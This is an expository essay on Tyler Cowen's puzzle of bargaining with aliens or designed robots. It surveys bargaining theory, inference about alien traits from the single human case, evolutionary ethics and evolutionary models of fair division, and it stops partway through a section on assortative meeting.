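# Bargaining with Unknown Aliens or Robots: What Traits to Expect, and What an Agent's Design History Reveals

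## The question and the bargaining theory it needs

In June 2008 the economist Tyler Cowen posted a puzzle called *How to bargain with aliens* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. You have met an alien race and must bargain with it by radio or some other signal, knowing only what you know about human beings. Which traits are overrepresented in humans, compared with the intelligent beings that a rerun of evolution would probably produce? Should you expect the aliens to be more or less benevolent than people? Cowen then asks whether it matters if the aliens have shown superior technology, and whether that makes them more or less cooperative towards outsiders. Next he supposes that they are robots, like the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*, except that you know only that somebody once designed them, and asks how the answer changes. Finally, he supposes that their designers were themselves designed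 robots, and asks whether the number of levels of robot design makes a difference.

The puzzle belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Cowen asks what to believe about the aliens before any exchange has taken place, not what to offer them. Bargaining theory makes those beliefs useful, because the way a prize is split depends heavily on how patient each party is. The theory also helps separate the traits that affect a deal from the many that do not.

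### Bargains, types and priors

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players would all gain by cooperating but disagree about the terms. In his example, Aruna will sell her house for anything above £50,000 and Mohan will pay anything up to £70,000. Every price in between leaves both better off, so they have £20,000 to divide. If they fail to agree, she keeps the house and he keeps his money, and that pair of outcomes is the disagreement point. For two civilisations joined only by a radio link, the disagreement point is roughly silence, with each going on as before. A commenter at Marginal Revolution observed that bargaining presumes some interest in exchange on the other side, and that anyone who takes part in a radio conversation has presumably shown it.

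Aruna may not know how badly Mohan needs somewhere to live. Game theorists use the word "type" for the private facts about a bargainer that the other side can only guess at, such as its values, its patience and what it has bound itself to do. Harsanyi (1967) introduced the idea in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to avoid an infinite regress. A player's best move depends on what she believes about her opponent's payoffs, but also on what she believes he believes about hers, and so on. In Harsanyi's model, chance draws a type for each player before play starts, from a probability distribution that both players know, and each player sees only her own type. A player's prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible types before any exchange.

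The assumption that both players know the same distribution is a strong one here. Two wool merchants from the same town might roughly agree on what wool merchants are like, but two species with no shared history have no such common background. Harsanyi extends the theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but someone still has to supply those probabilities. Cowen is asking what they are. An evolved alien, an alien with better technology and a robot built by robots are drawn from different distributions, and the puzzle is how much those distributions differ.

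### Nash's solution, and what it costs to dislike risk

Suppose for the moment that each side knows the other's type. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed exactly that, and asked what two highly rational parties of equal bargaining skill should expect to get. His answer was to take each side's gain in utility over the disagreement point, multiply the two gains, and pick the deal that makes the product largest. In symbols, the parties maximise

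(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u is what a side gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. Nash did not choose the product because it looked fair. He laid down a few conditions and proved that they lead to the product: the parties leave no joint gain unclaimed, they gain equally when their positions are mirror images, and striking out options that they would have passed over anyway changes nothing.

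One of Nash's examples suits a first trade between strangers because it involves no money. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and value them differently. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. This leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, but the two gains can't be compared, since each man's are measured in his own units. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would not change the chosen trade. The rule doesn't require comparing one party's satisfaction with the other's, so it is convenient when we don't know how the other party's mind is built.

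Where the parties divide money and each values every extra pound equally, the rule gives them equal profits. A side with a better fallback gets a larger share. If one side would have the equivalent of a fifth of the prize without a deal and the other would have nothing, the first gets 60 per cent. Muthoo adds that an alternative a party can collect only by walking out affects the split only if it is better than the deal they would otherwise reach. If Aruna and Mohan are equally patient, they settle at £60,000. A rival buyer's standing offer of £59,000 doesn't raise that price, because Mohan knows Aruna would not take it, but an offer of £62,000 raises it to £62,000.

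A party's attitude to risk affects the bargain through the shape of its utility function. Suppose two parties divide one unit and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first gets a share x and values it at x, so it is risk-neutral. The second gets 1 − x and values it at √(1 − x), which makes it risk-averse. It is indifferent between a quarter of the unit for certain and an even chance of the whole. The Nash product is then x√(1 − x), and setting its slope to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. The second party gets one third, but would get half if it were also risk-neutral.

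Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, derives the same tendency in a different way. In his model, each side chooses how tough to be, being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown, and the more risk-averse side gets the smaller share.

Still, this result is less general than it looks. Volij and Winter (2000), in *On Risk Aversion And Bargaining Outcomes*, replaced the standard theory of risky choice with a rival one and found that risk attitudes then matter only when both parties are risk-lovers, in which case the more cautious one gains. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, dropped the assumption that the parties know each other. He found that one party's greater caution can then hurt its opponent, and that a party may want to seem more cautious than it is. In laboratory experiments, *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* found that the party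 that bears the risk can profit from bearing it. Nobody knows how an alien weighs gambles, so the two-thirds figure can at best indicate the direction of the effect.

### Patience and alternating offers

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982. In his model, one party proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They take turns in this way with no fixed end. A share is worth less to each party the later it arrives. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values a share received one round later at 90 per cent of the same share now, so a higher factor means more patience.

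Call the factors δ₁ and δ₂. Let x be what the first party keeps when it proposes, and y what the second keeps when it proposes. The first party needs to offer just enough to match what the second could get by waiting a round, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the pair gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

and the parties agree at once, since neither has anything to learn by waiting. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8 the first proposer gets 0.2/0.28, about 71 per cent. Some of that comes from speaking first, but most of the advantage is patience: if the impatient party opens instead, the patient one still takes 64 per cent. Were the two to swap offers almost without pause, while discounting time as before, the order would stop mattering and the patient party would get about 68 per cent.

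A radio link between stars has the opposite effect. If two parties a hundred light years apart each discount the future at 1 per cent a year, the prize loses about 63 per cent of its present value while each message travels, and the formula gives whoever speaks first about 73 per cent of the prize.

Patience in this sense depends partly on temperament, and evolution probably influenced how impatient humans are. It also depends on circumstance. Muthoo points to unions with large strike funds and firms with full warehouses, which can hold out longer for a deal. An alien might outlast a human negotiator just because it has larger reserves.

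### The ultimatum game

When players lose so much by waiting that neither can hold out for a counter-offer, Rubinstein's model becomes the ultimatum game, which has only one offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum. The other, the responder, either accepts that division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer next to nothing.

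People do not play the ultimatum game that way. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, described in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, and Falk gives the figures in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an even split. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. In *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency*, Rabin (1997) takes this as proof that a party with enormous bargaining power may still fail to collect the whole surplus, though he also warns against drawing general lessons from such a special game.

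One reason to refuse free money is fairness. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt suppose that some people care about equity. A responder who gets a share s of the sum falls behind the proposer by 1 − 2s, and each unit of that gap lowers her utility by α. She gains from accepting only if s − α(1 − 2s) is above zero, so she rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). If α = 1, her cut-off is one third, as shown in the tutorial *Fehr-Schmidt inequality aversion*.

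Spite can produce the same cut-off. In *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, Bolle and Otto define a player's utility as its own income plus *a* times the other player's income, where *a* is negative for a spiteful player. Such a player refuses any share below −*a*/(1 − *a*), which is again one third when *a* is −0.5.

So a refusal at 30 per cent doesn't show whether a party minds unfairness or enjoys its partner's losses. Only the spiteful party would still pay to take money from a partner who was already the poorer of the two. If an alien rejects a low offer, we learn that it has a threshold but very little about its motives.

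Either trait benefits its owner if the other side knows about it. Under Nash's rule, a party with a = −0.5 gets two thirds of the prize from an egoist. If the spite is hidden, the other side still makes a low offer, the spiteful party refuses it, and both lose the deal. Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* treats the weight that a player gives to the other's income as private information that varies across the population, so kindness and malice become part of a player's type like any other trait.

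### Commitment and honesty

A committed party is bound, by itself or by somebody else, to a course of action even when departing from it would benefit that party. Muthoo quotes an example that Thomas Schelling published in 1960. Union officials want $2 and expect management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would come home with much less than $2. The officials now cannot accept less without losing their positions, and because management can see this, the constraint gives them bargaining power. The tactic works only if backing down would do them considerable harm. If both sides use it, they may deadlock.

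Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, survey models in which each side has some small chance of being a type that demands a fixed share and never takes less. Flexible parties then have a reason to bluff by imitating the stubborn ones, and each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose that both sides demand 60 per cent, both discount at 5 per cent a year, and each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will never give in. In the basic model each side concedes at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and the standoff can last 46 years. At the start, a flexible party's expected payoff is 40 per cent of the prize, the same as it would get by giving in on the first day. A party does better if it is patient. It also does better if its demand is modest, because a rival loses more by delaying when the offer is generous.

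In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) added stubborn types to a laboratory version of the game. Their subjects imitated the stubborn types, as the theory predicts, but made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than it predicted.

Honesty matters for the related reason that types are private. Suppose that only Aruna knows whether her house is sound. She has good reason to say it is sound even if it is full of faults. Mohan knows this, so he may refuse to pay even the lowest price she would accept for a sound house. If the house is in fact sound, a trade that would have helped both of them fails, and her word alone can't prevent this. Delay can sometimes convey the information credibly because it involves a loss. In Muthoo's account, parties use strikes and even wars in this way to convey what they privately know. If the other side could check a bargainer's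 honesty, both would avoid that loss.

### Why benevolence and toughness are separate questions

The table sets out how each trait tends to move a deal when everything else stays the same.

| Trait | Effect on its owner's share | Effect on reaching a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Raises it | None if each side knows the other's type |
| Aversion to risk | Usually lowers it | Makes its owner keener to avoid breakdown |
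| Fairness | Raises it, if known, when offers would otherwise be low | Very unequal offers fail |
| Spite | Raises it, if known | Low offers fail |
| Commitment | Raises it, if the other side believes it and has room to give way | Two incompatible commitments can end in stalemate |
| Honesty | Gives up the gains from bluffing | Saves trades that suspicion would kill |
| Benevolence | Usually lowers it | Widens the range of offers that its owner will accept |

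Benevolence means giving weight to another's interests for their own sake, and in the formula for spite it is a positive a. By itself, it usually weakens a bargainer's position. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020) rework Rubinstein's game in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* and find that a player's share falls with its own altruism and rises with its own spite. Under Nash's rule, a party with a = 0.25 gets a third of the prize when bargaining with an egoist. But Montero shows in *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games* that when parties compete for partners and are patient enough, the most altruistic one can earn the most, although this advantage fades as they become even more patient.

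A benevolent alien would not necessarily be easy to bargain with, because benevolence comes with other traits that may outweigh it. If the egoist in the last example has the cautious party's square-root utility, the benevolent side's share rises from 33 to 56 per cent.

Human negotiators show the same separation. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) pooled 28 studies and treated a negotiator's motive, prosocial or egoistic, as one variable and resistance to yielding as another. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. Presumably a kind negotiator who gives way at once stops before finding a trade that would suit both sides better. Someone bargaining with an unknown party may therefore get a better deal if that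 party is benevolent and stubborn than if it is benevolent and yields easily.

The two questions differ most when one side does not need the other's consent. Nash confined his theory to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without agreement. Two civilisations that can only exchange signals nearly meet that condition. If one side can cross the distance and take what it wants, the condition fails, and the weaker side's patience, nerve and commitments may make little difference. The outcome for the weaker side then depends largely on whether the stronger side cares about the weaker one. But an egoist can be a good trading partner for as long as trade remains the easiest way for it to get what it wants.

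## What can be inferred from one known intelligent species

In 1798, Immanuel Kant discussed a problem related to Cowen's question about which human traits are unusual. In a passage quoted in *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves* (Asla 2017), he called the problem of stating the character of the human species insoluble. He argued that to say what sets apart a rational being that lives on Earth, we would have to compare it with a rational being from somewhere else, and we have never met one.

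Kant was right that we can't tell what is distinctive about a case by looking at it alone. But one case does support a guess about the next, and we can calculate how strong that guess is. Its strength depends on what we believed beforehand and on how we came to observe this case.

### The arithmetic of a single case

Take a trait that a species either has or lacks, such as a habit of refusing very low offers, and let p be the share of intelligent species that have it. Someone who knows nothing about p might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before looking at humans, that person gives any species an even chance of having the trait. Humans turn out to have it. By Bayes' rule, each value of p gains weight in proportion to how strongly it predicted this, which is p itself, so the flat density becomes 2p. The chance that the next species has the trait is the average of p under the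 new density:

∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will succeed after k successes in n trials. One known intelligent species with a trait counts as one success in one trial, so the rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next intelligent species will have it too. On the same assumptions, there is still a one in four chance that most intelligent species lack the trait.

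The figure also depends on how many possibilities we started with, which we cannot learn by studying humans more closely. Suppose dispositions towards strangers come in three kinds, benevolent, indifferent and hostile, and we started with no idea how common each was. If we generously count humans as benevolent, the chance that the next species is benevolent is (1 + 1)/(1 + 3), or one half. With ten kinds, it is 2/11, about 18 per cent.

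Patience comes in degrees, so it needs a different calculation. Let h be the human value and m the prior mean, our guess at the average intelligent species before we look at humans. We are unsure of the true average, with variance τ², and individual species scatter around it with variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best guess for an alien is

wh + (1 − w)m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The guess always lies between the human value and the prior mean, and it lies halfway when the two variances are equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the prior mean is 3 per cent, and both standard deviations are one percentage point. We should then expect an alien to discount at 4 per cent. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, when offers alternate quickly, such an alien would get about 56 per cent of the prize, compared with half for an alien as impatient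 as we are.

Looking at humans moved the guess by a full point, but it reduced the standard deviation of our forecast for the alien only from 1.41 points to 1.22. The weight w is also a guess, because nobody can estimate the variation between species from a sample of one. If σ² were three times τ², the best guess would be 3.5 per cent. Anyone who thinks that minds vary greatly should therefore give little weight to the human example and a lot to m, which has to come from somewhere other than humans.

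### Where the mediocrity principle fails

Under the mediocrity principle, we assume that our planet and species are typical of their kind until we learn otherwise. *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* (Ruhmkorff and Jiang, 2019) explains how the astrophysicist Richard Gott turned this principle into a forecasting method. Gott treats the present as a random moment in humanity's lifetime, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it falls in the middle 95 per cent of that lifetime. Since humans have existed for about 200,000 years, he calculates a 95 per cent chance that they will last between 5,128 and 7.8 million more years. The upper figure is more than 1,500 times the lower, so even when the principle holds, it supports only imprecise predictions.

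This inference fails completely for traits we needed in order to ask about aliens. For example, any species that asks about aliens can reason about things it has never seen. Even if only one living planet in a billion produced such a species, every species that asks would have the trait. In the calculation above, what we see would then be equally likely for every value of p, so the observation would leave the chance at one half.

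The same goes for the traits needed to build a radio. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* notes that of the millions of lineages that have arisen since complex life appeared, only one produced a technological civilisation. It concludes that technology results from particular circumstances and is not an inevitable trend. That may well be true, but the first species to develop technology will nearly always find that it is the only one so far, whether technology is a rare accident or just slow to arrive.

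If an alien has sent us a radio signal, we don't have to infer from the human case that it can build a transmitter, however rare that ability is among living things. It is harder to infer whether the alien is patient, fair or kind to strangers, because it isn't clear how much of these traits a species needs to develop radio or to survive for long afterwards.

### The populous-species argument

A subtler bias affects traits that we might easily have lacked. Simpson (2015) notes in *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* that over 98 per cent of people live in a country more populous than the median, and applies the same reasoning to planets. If intelligent species differ in population size, most observers belong to the populous ones, and we should expect to belong to one too. We are therefore probably more likely than the average civilisation to have any trait that tends to accompany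 a large population.

Simpson compares this to a loaded die. We can infer nothing about the numbers on the other faces from one roll of a fair die. But if each face comes up in proportion to its number, a roll of ten suggests that the other faces are not much higher than ten. In his model, the chance that a random observer lives in a civilisation with some trait is proportional to the share of civilisations that have the trait, multiplied by the average of x/R among them, where x is a civilisation's population and R is how long its individuals live. Shorter lives raise this chance because more individuals then fit into the same stretch of time.

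Simpson's best-known application is to body size. Among animals, population falls roughly as body mass to the power of three quarters, while lifespan grows as mass to the power of one quarter, so x/R is inversely proportional to mass. Starting from a single 70-kilogram human, Simpson concluded that the median intelligent species weighs 314 kilograms, about as much as a polar bear. Ruhmkorff and Jiang think a grizzly is a closer match. The Huffington Post (2015) reported that the astrobiologist Duncan Forgan told Newsweek the size calculation was reasonable.

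Patience affects how a species bargains, and it may well affect population too. Ruhmkorff and Jiang list some characteristics that should go with large populations, including antibiotics, a vegetarian diet and an inability to plan together to conserve resources, which is a kind of collective impatience. Suppose that impatient species are on average four times as numerous as patient ones, and that a share q of intelligent species are impatient. A random observer then belongs to an impatient species with probability 4q/(1 + 3q), which is higher than q. Putting this into Laplace's calculation lowers the chance that the next species shares our impatience from 67 per cent to 60 per cent. As the assumed population ratio rises above four, the chance falls towards 50 per cent, the figure for a trait that every observer must have.

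All of this assumes that we are a random draw from all observers. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016), debating Simpson on his blog, saw no justification for that, because no actual process drew us at random. He also asked why we should sample creatures and not cells, families or societies. If we count as a random draw from species instead, the population effect disappears and the estimate returns to Laplace's two thirds.

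Simpson's defence, set out again in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), starts from the premise that you are a fairly ordinary human, so if you didn't know your country, you should bet on a populous one. Likewise, if humans had settled several planets and you didn't know which was yours, you should bet on a populous one. Simpson sees no reason why the bet should change if the people on those planets had evolved separately. But a human colonist might not know which planet she was on, whereas none of us has ever been unsure of being human. One of Gelman's commenters similarly objected that it means little to speak of the probability of having been born as somebody else.

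The astronomer David Hogg objected instead that the result amounts to expecting things to resemble the one case we have seen, skewed somewhat towards whatever the prior already favoured. This roughly describes the weighted average for patience.

Ruhmkorff and Jiang accept the direction of Simpson's inference but reject his numbers. The rule linking body mass to population density fits only humans before farming. At today's density, it would predict that a human weighs 0.17 kilograms. The 314-kilogram figure also depends heavily on how much Simpson allowed body mass to vary between species, and he chose the upper limit more or less by judgement. A small population doesn't require large bodies either. About 12,000 years ago, between 1 and 15 million humans had spread over most of the Earth, and the typical civilisation in Simpson's illustration has 15 million members. So if we grant the random-draw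 assumption, we can infer which way a trait like impatience is probably skewed in humans, but not by how much.

### Human values or the processes behind them

The prior mean for patience or benevolence has to rest on some account of how minds come to have such traits. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld argues that agents who reason alike have grounds to serve each other's values even if they can never communicate. He therefore needed such an account to learn what distant civilisations care about, and he describes two ways of finding out.

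One approach is to study what humans value and assume that others resemble us. Oesterheld concentrates on what people want for distant places and times, since we would be distant from the aliens. He cites experiments in which Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as marijuana legalization or successful action on climate change. People supported the change today if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Expected gains in wealth, technology or competence had much less influence on their support, or none. Oesterheld treats the finding as tentative. It also doesn't show that people are benevolent, since someone can want distant people to be kind without being willing to give anything up for them.

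The other way is to study the processes that produce values, chiefly biological and cultural evolution, and work out what they would produce elsewhere. Oesterheld thinks this would be enough in principle, even without human examples, but such processes are very hard to predict.

Oesterheld therefore proposes combining them. We would list human values as candidates, then ask whether evolution tends to favour each one or whether humans acquired it through an accident of their history. Values that evolution favours should be common among aliens, and accidental ones rare. This resembles the weighted average for patience, in which the human figure comes from observation and the prior mean comes from theory. He adds that we would also need to think of values that nobody on Earth holds.

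He also warns against just-so stories, explanations made up afterwards for why some human trait was bound to evolve. We could easily write one about the ultimatum game. We might say that people refuse low offers because, in a small band, anyone known to accept them would get nothing better, and that any social species will therefore refuse them too. But if people accepted every offer, we could just as easily say that hungry foragers had to take whatever they could get. An explanation that would have fitted either result gives us no reason to expect the trait in aliens. A better one would make a risky prediction about another species, which animal experiments could test.

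*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that simple reasoning can considerably narrow the range of values aliens are likely to have, though its author knew of nobody working on the problem. A commenter replied that current ideas about alien life are largely guesswork and recommended Robert Freitas's *Xenology*, a sprawling work from the 1970s, partly as a reminder of how much the guesses change.

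### Minsky's case for shared concepts

Some writers think that evolution greatly limits how aliens can think. For example, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), expected that we could converse with aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours, though he called his arguments very weak.

His economics argument starts from the premise that every mind has limited time, space and materials. To solve hard problems within those limits, a mind needs symbols for objects, causes and goals, and a way to split a large goal into smaller ones. A mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole could hardly learn anything, since no two scenes are the same in every detail.

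According to the sparseness argument, some useful ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine every possible computer program, starting with the shortest. They wrote the programs as Turing machines, imaginary devices that read and write symbols by following a small table of rules. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so Minsky and Bobrow examined only the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted in a primitive way, by making a string of symbols one longer, again and again.

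Minsky concluded that any search that starts with simple processes will find counting early, long before it finds another system that does the same job. He asks the reader to try removing the number 4 from arithmetic. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Making the rest of arithmetic consistent with this change only gives the old numbers new names.

A few thousand machines in one notation are a small sample of all possible processes, but it is hard to imagine anyone building a radio without being able to count. Minsky also expects aliens to share the idea of utility, and thinks these shared concepts would help in arranging trade. We could probably make an offer that the other side understood.

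Arithmetic ability doesn't show whether an alien would accept an offer, because a spiteful player has to subtract as accurately as a kind one. Minsky says that we and aliens will be able to converse "provided they are motivated to cooperate", but he assumes that motive without deriving it. He also expects sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. The weight that one party gives to another's income can range from spite through indifference to generosity, and neighbouring values work almost equally well. If one value is simplest, it is probably zero, which would make the bargainer an egoist.

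### Whether morality travels

The philosopher Holmes Rolston claims more for morality than Minsky did. In *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* (2014), he suggests that the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would have them treat you, may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. He thinks we might learn more by asking aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises or be just than by asking them the value of pi. Rolston accepts that ethics is a human activity with a basis in biology, but science is a human activity too, and its results hold elsewhere.

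Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, had raised the question in *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* (1985), which appeared in the same volume as Minsky's essay and dealt with extraterrestrial evolution, science and morality. A year later, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson criticised treating ethical premises like mathematical propositions that owe nothing to human evolution. If our morality depends on how our ancestors happened to evolve, aliens with a different past could have a very different morality. Ruse later returned to the subject through the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, and concluded that even aliens' mathematics and logic might differ considerably from ours.

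Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Ruse that our moral capacity evolved, much as Charles Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man*, but argues that a radically different alien morality is impossible. Darwin's view seems to conflict with that claim, because he supposed in the same book that if people were reared like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

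In *Xenology*, Freitas gives another counterexample to the claim that every intelligent being must recognise the Golden Rule. Intelligent but solitary creatures, something like clever octopuses, might have no notion of truth-telling or reciprocity because they had never seriously had to deal with one another. This is a weaker objection to expecting the rule from aliens we contact by radio, since it is hard to see how solitary creatures would build a radio telescope.

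A sociable species could still be hostile to aliens. In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), an essay for Cato Unbound, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species whose ancestors competed mainly with another intelligent species rather than with rival bands of their own kind. Its members might be truthful and just among themselves, yet feel an automatic hostility to any other intelligent being and think peace with aliens insane.

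Rolston and Ruse may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Species on every inhabited planet could follow a rule such as "treat others as you would have them treat you" and still differ about who counts as "others". Someone bargaining with aliens needs to know whether the aliens count humans, and neither philosopher's argument settles that. Reciprocity among the aliens themselves is only weak evidence that they would be benevolent towards outsiders.

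### Todd and Miller on universal adaptations

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, base their argument on the physical world, where it is easier to say what alien life must have faced. Food, shelter and mates come in patches almost everywhere, because raw materials clump together and living things reproduce close to home. Any animal that moves must therefore decide when to leave one patch and look for another. In theory, it should leave when its rate of return falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time. Many animals come close to this by following simple rules, such as leaving after a certain time without finding anything.

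Todd and Miller think that evolution then reuses this machinery for social life and abstract thought. When people have three minutes to name as many animals as they can, they run through one cluster, such as the big cats, and then jump to another, timing the jumps much as an efficient forager would. In another experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch of a spatial search task also stayed longer in each patch of memory when they later solved anagrams. Similarly, disgust may have begun as a defence against parasites and later spread to cheats and liars.

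The rule for leaving a patch would also work for breaking off negotiations. An alien that follows it will compare our offer with what it could find elsewhere, like any bargainer with an outside option. Todd and Miller also predict that aliens might share our tendency to hoard ideas, a mistake that comes from handling ideas with rules meant for food, which is lost when given away. Two civilisations linked only by radio can trade only information, and a bargainer with this habit would demand too much for it.

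They also advise taking nothing in an alien message at face value, because most signals on Earth evolved to influence the receiver, often for the sender's benefit. The power and duration of a transmission are hard to fake and may reveal more about the sender than its content does.

The argument from patches is the strongest, since it depends only on how resources and offspring are spread out. The case for reuse is weaker because it relies on humans and other animals with a common ancestry and related brain chemistry, so it can't show that evolution would take the same route from a separate start. Todd and Miller also limit their claims to minds that evolved naturally and have not yet begun to redesign themselves. Engineers can look for the best solution without building on old parts, so these predictions may not hold for the robots in Cowen's puzzle.

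### The charge of anthropomorphism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks that most imagined aliens are essentially human. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he applies the title phrase to minds more than to bodies, so even a being of pure crystal qualifies if it thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century.

Yudkowsky traces the error to the way we understand each other. A human brain is far too complicated to model piece by piece, so we predict other people by using our own brain to imitate theirs, in effect asking what we would do in their place. This works because people are built alike. Someone who imagines how an alien feels about a low offer will get a human reaction, with no sign that it is wrong. Yudkowsky does not think we can stop doing this by deciding to.

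*Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) finds that almost all imagined aliens borrow from life on Earth and from human history and psychology. H. G. Wells's Martians, for example, behaved like a colonial army. Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi each believed that they had picked up radio signals from Mars, but at frequencies that cannot pass through the Earth's ionosphere.

Benevolence seems especially easy to project onto aliens. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, observes that fictional aliens tend to reflect their inventors' philosophies. Carl Sagan, who had great faith in reason, wrote of aliens who were almost all-powerful, perfectly rational and kind, while David Brin's are as quarrelsome and confused as people. Neither writer had evidence about aliens, so their stories can't help us judge how kind real ones would be.

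Anthropomorphism counts the human case twice in the weighted average. The prior mean should be estimated without reference to humans, but if we estimate it by imagining an alien, the human value influences it. Suppose the human discount rate is 5 per cent and the prior mean and human rate are weighted equally. Someone who should have set the prior mean at 3 per cent sets it at 4.5 because the aliens they imagined were rather like us. Their best guess is then 4.75 per cent instead of 4, which is close to the human rate and makes theory and observation appear to agree.

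Yudkowsky's criticism applies most to arguments that rely on intuition about what a reasonable alien would want, including much of the debate about the Golden Rule. It applies less to Minsky's search, which involved running machines rather than imagining being one, or to the rule for leaving a patch, which a biologist can derive without asking how foraging feels. Kracher likewise thinks that imagination becomes useful once it has to respect constraints. He retells a story in which a saddler attributes a professor's daring new saddle design to the professor's ignorance of horses.

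Biologists once had a similar habit of attributing human motives to natural selection. They stopped, but Yudkowsky doubts that good sense would have persuaded them without clear mathematics and overwhelming experimental evidence.

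## Mathematical models of how bargaining traits evolve

Mathematical models make it harder to slip human motives into an account of evolution, because the modeller has to write down every assumption. A computer can then run a very simple version of evolution thousands of times, from different starting points, to see what kind of bargainer evolves. The outcome depends on who meets whom, what the parties can see of each other, and what offspring inherit. These conditions may differ from planet to planet, so we can apply a result to aliens only if its assumptions probably held for their ancestors too.

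### Dividing a cake

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied the evolution of fairness with a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Suppose players can demand only a third, a half or two thirds. The table shows what a player gets for each demand.

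| Own demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Each player inherits her demand rather than reasoning about it, meets others at random in a large population, and leaves offspring in proportion to the cake she collects. Biologists call this rule the replicator dynamics. It also describes people who imitate whoever is doing well.

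If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A rare mutant who demands a third gets only a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing, so neither can spread and equal division is stable.

A population in which half the players demand one third and the other half demand two thirds is stable too. The modest players always get their third. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest player, which happens half the time, and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average a third. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their numbers fall. A mutant who demands half gets it only from the modest players and averages a quarter, which is less than either type gets. Everyone in this population therefore averages a third, although they would all get half if everyone demanded half.

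Which of the two a population reaches depends on where it starts. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (Wagner, 2012) ran the game from 50,000 random starting mixtures, and about 72 per cent of them led to equal division. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) cut the cake into ten pieces instead of three. Of 100,000 runs, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding five pieces, 27,469 with a mixture of demands for four and six, and only 38 with a mixture of demands for one and nine.

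These percentages are calculated as if every starting mixture were equally likely. Real populations may start almost anywhere, so the percentages are not the chances that a given alien species is fair. The replicator dynamics also assumes that offspring copy a parent exactly. Even a simple model of sexual inheritance can lead to very different stable mixtures of demands.

### When like meets like

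The unequal mixture survives only because fair players rarely meet each other. Suppose that a fraction e of each player's meetings are with her own type and the rest are random. Greedy players still average a third once their numbers have settled, so they must still meet a modest player half the time. A rare fair mutant also meets a modest player half the time, but now she meets her own type in a further fraction e of cases. Her average is

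½(½ + e),

which is more than a third as soon as e is above one sixth. Beyond that point fair players can invade the unequal mixture, while equal division remains as stable as before.

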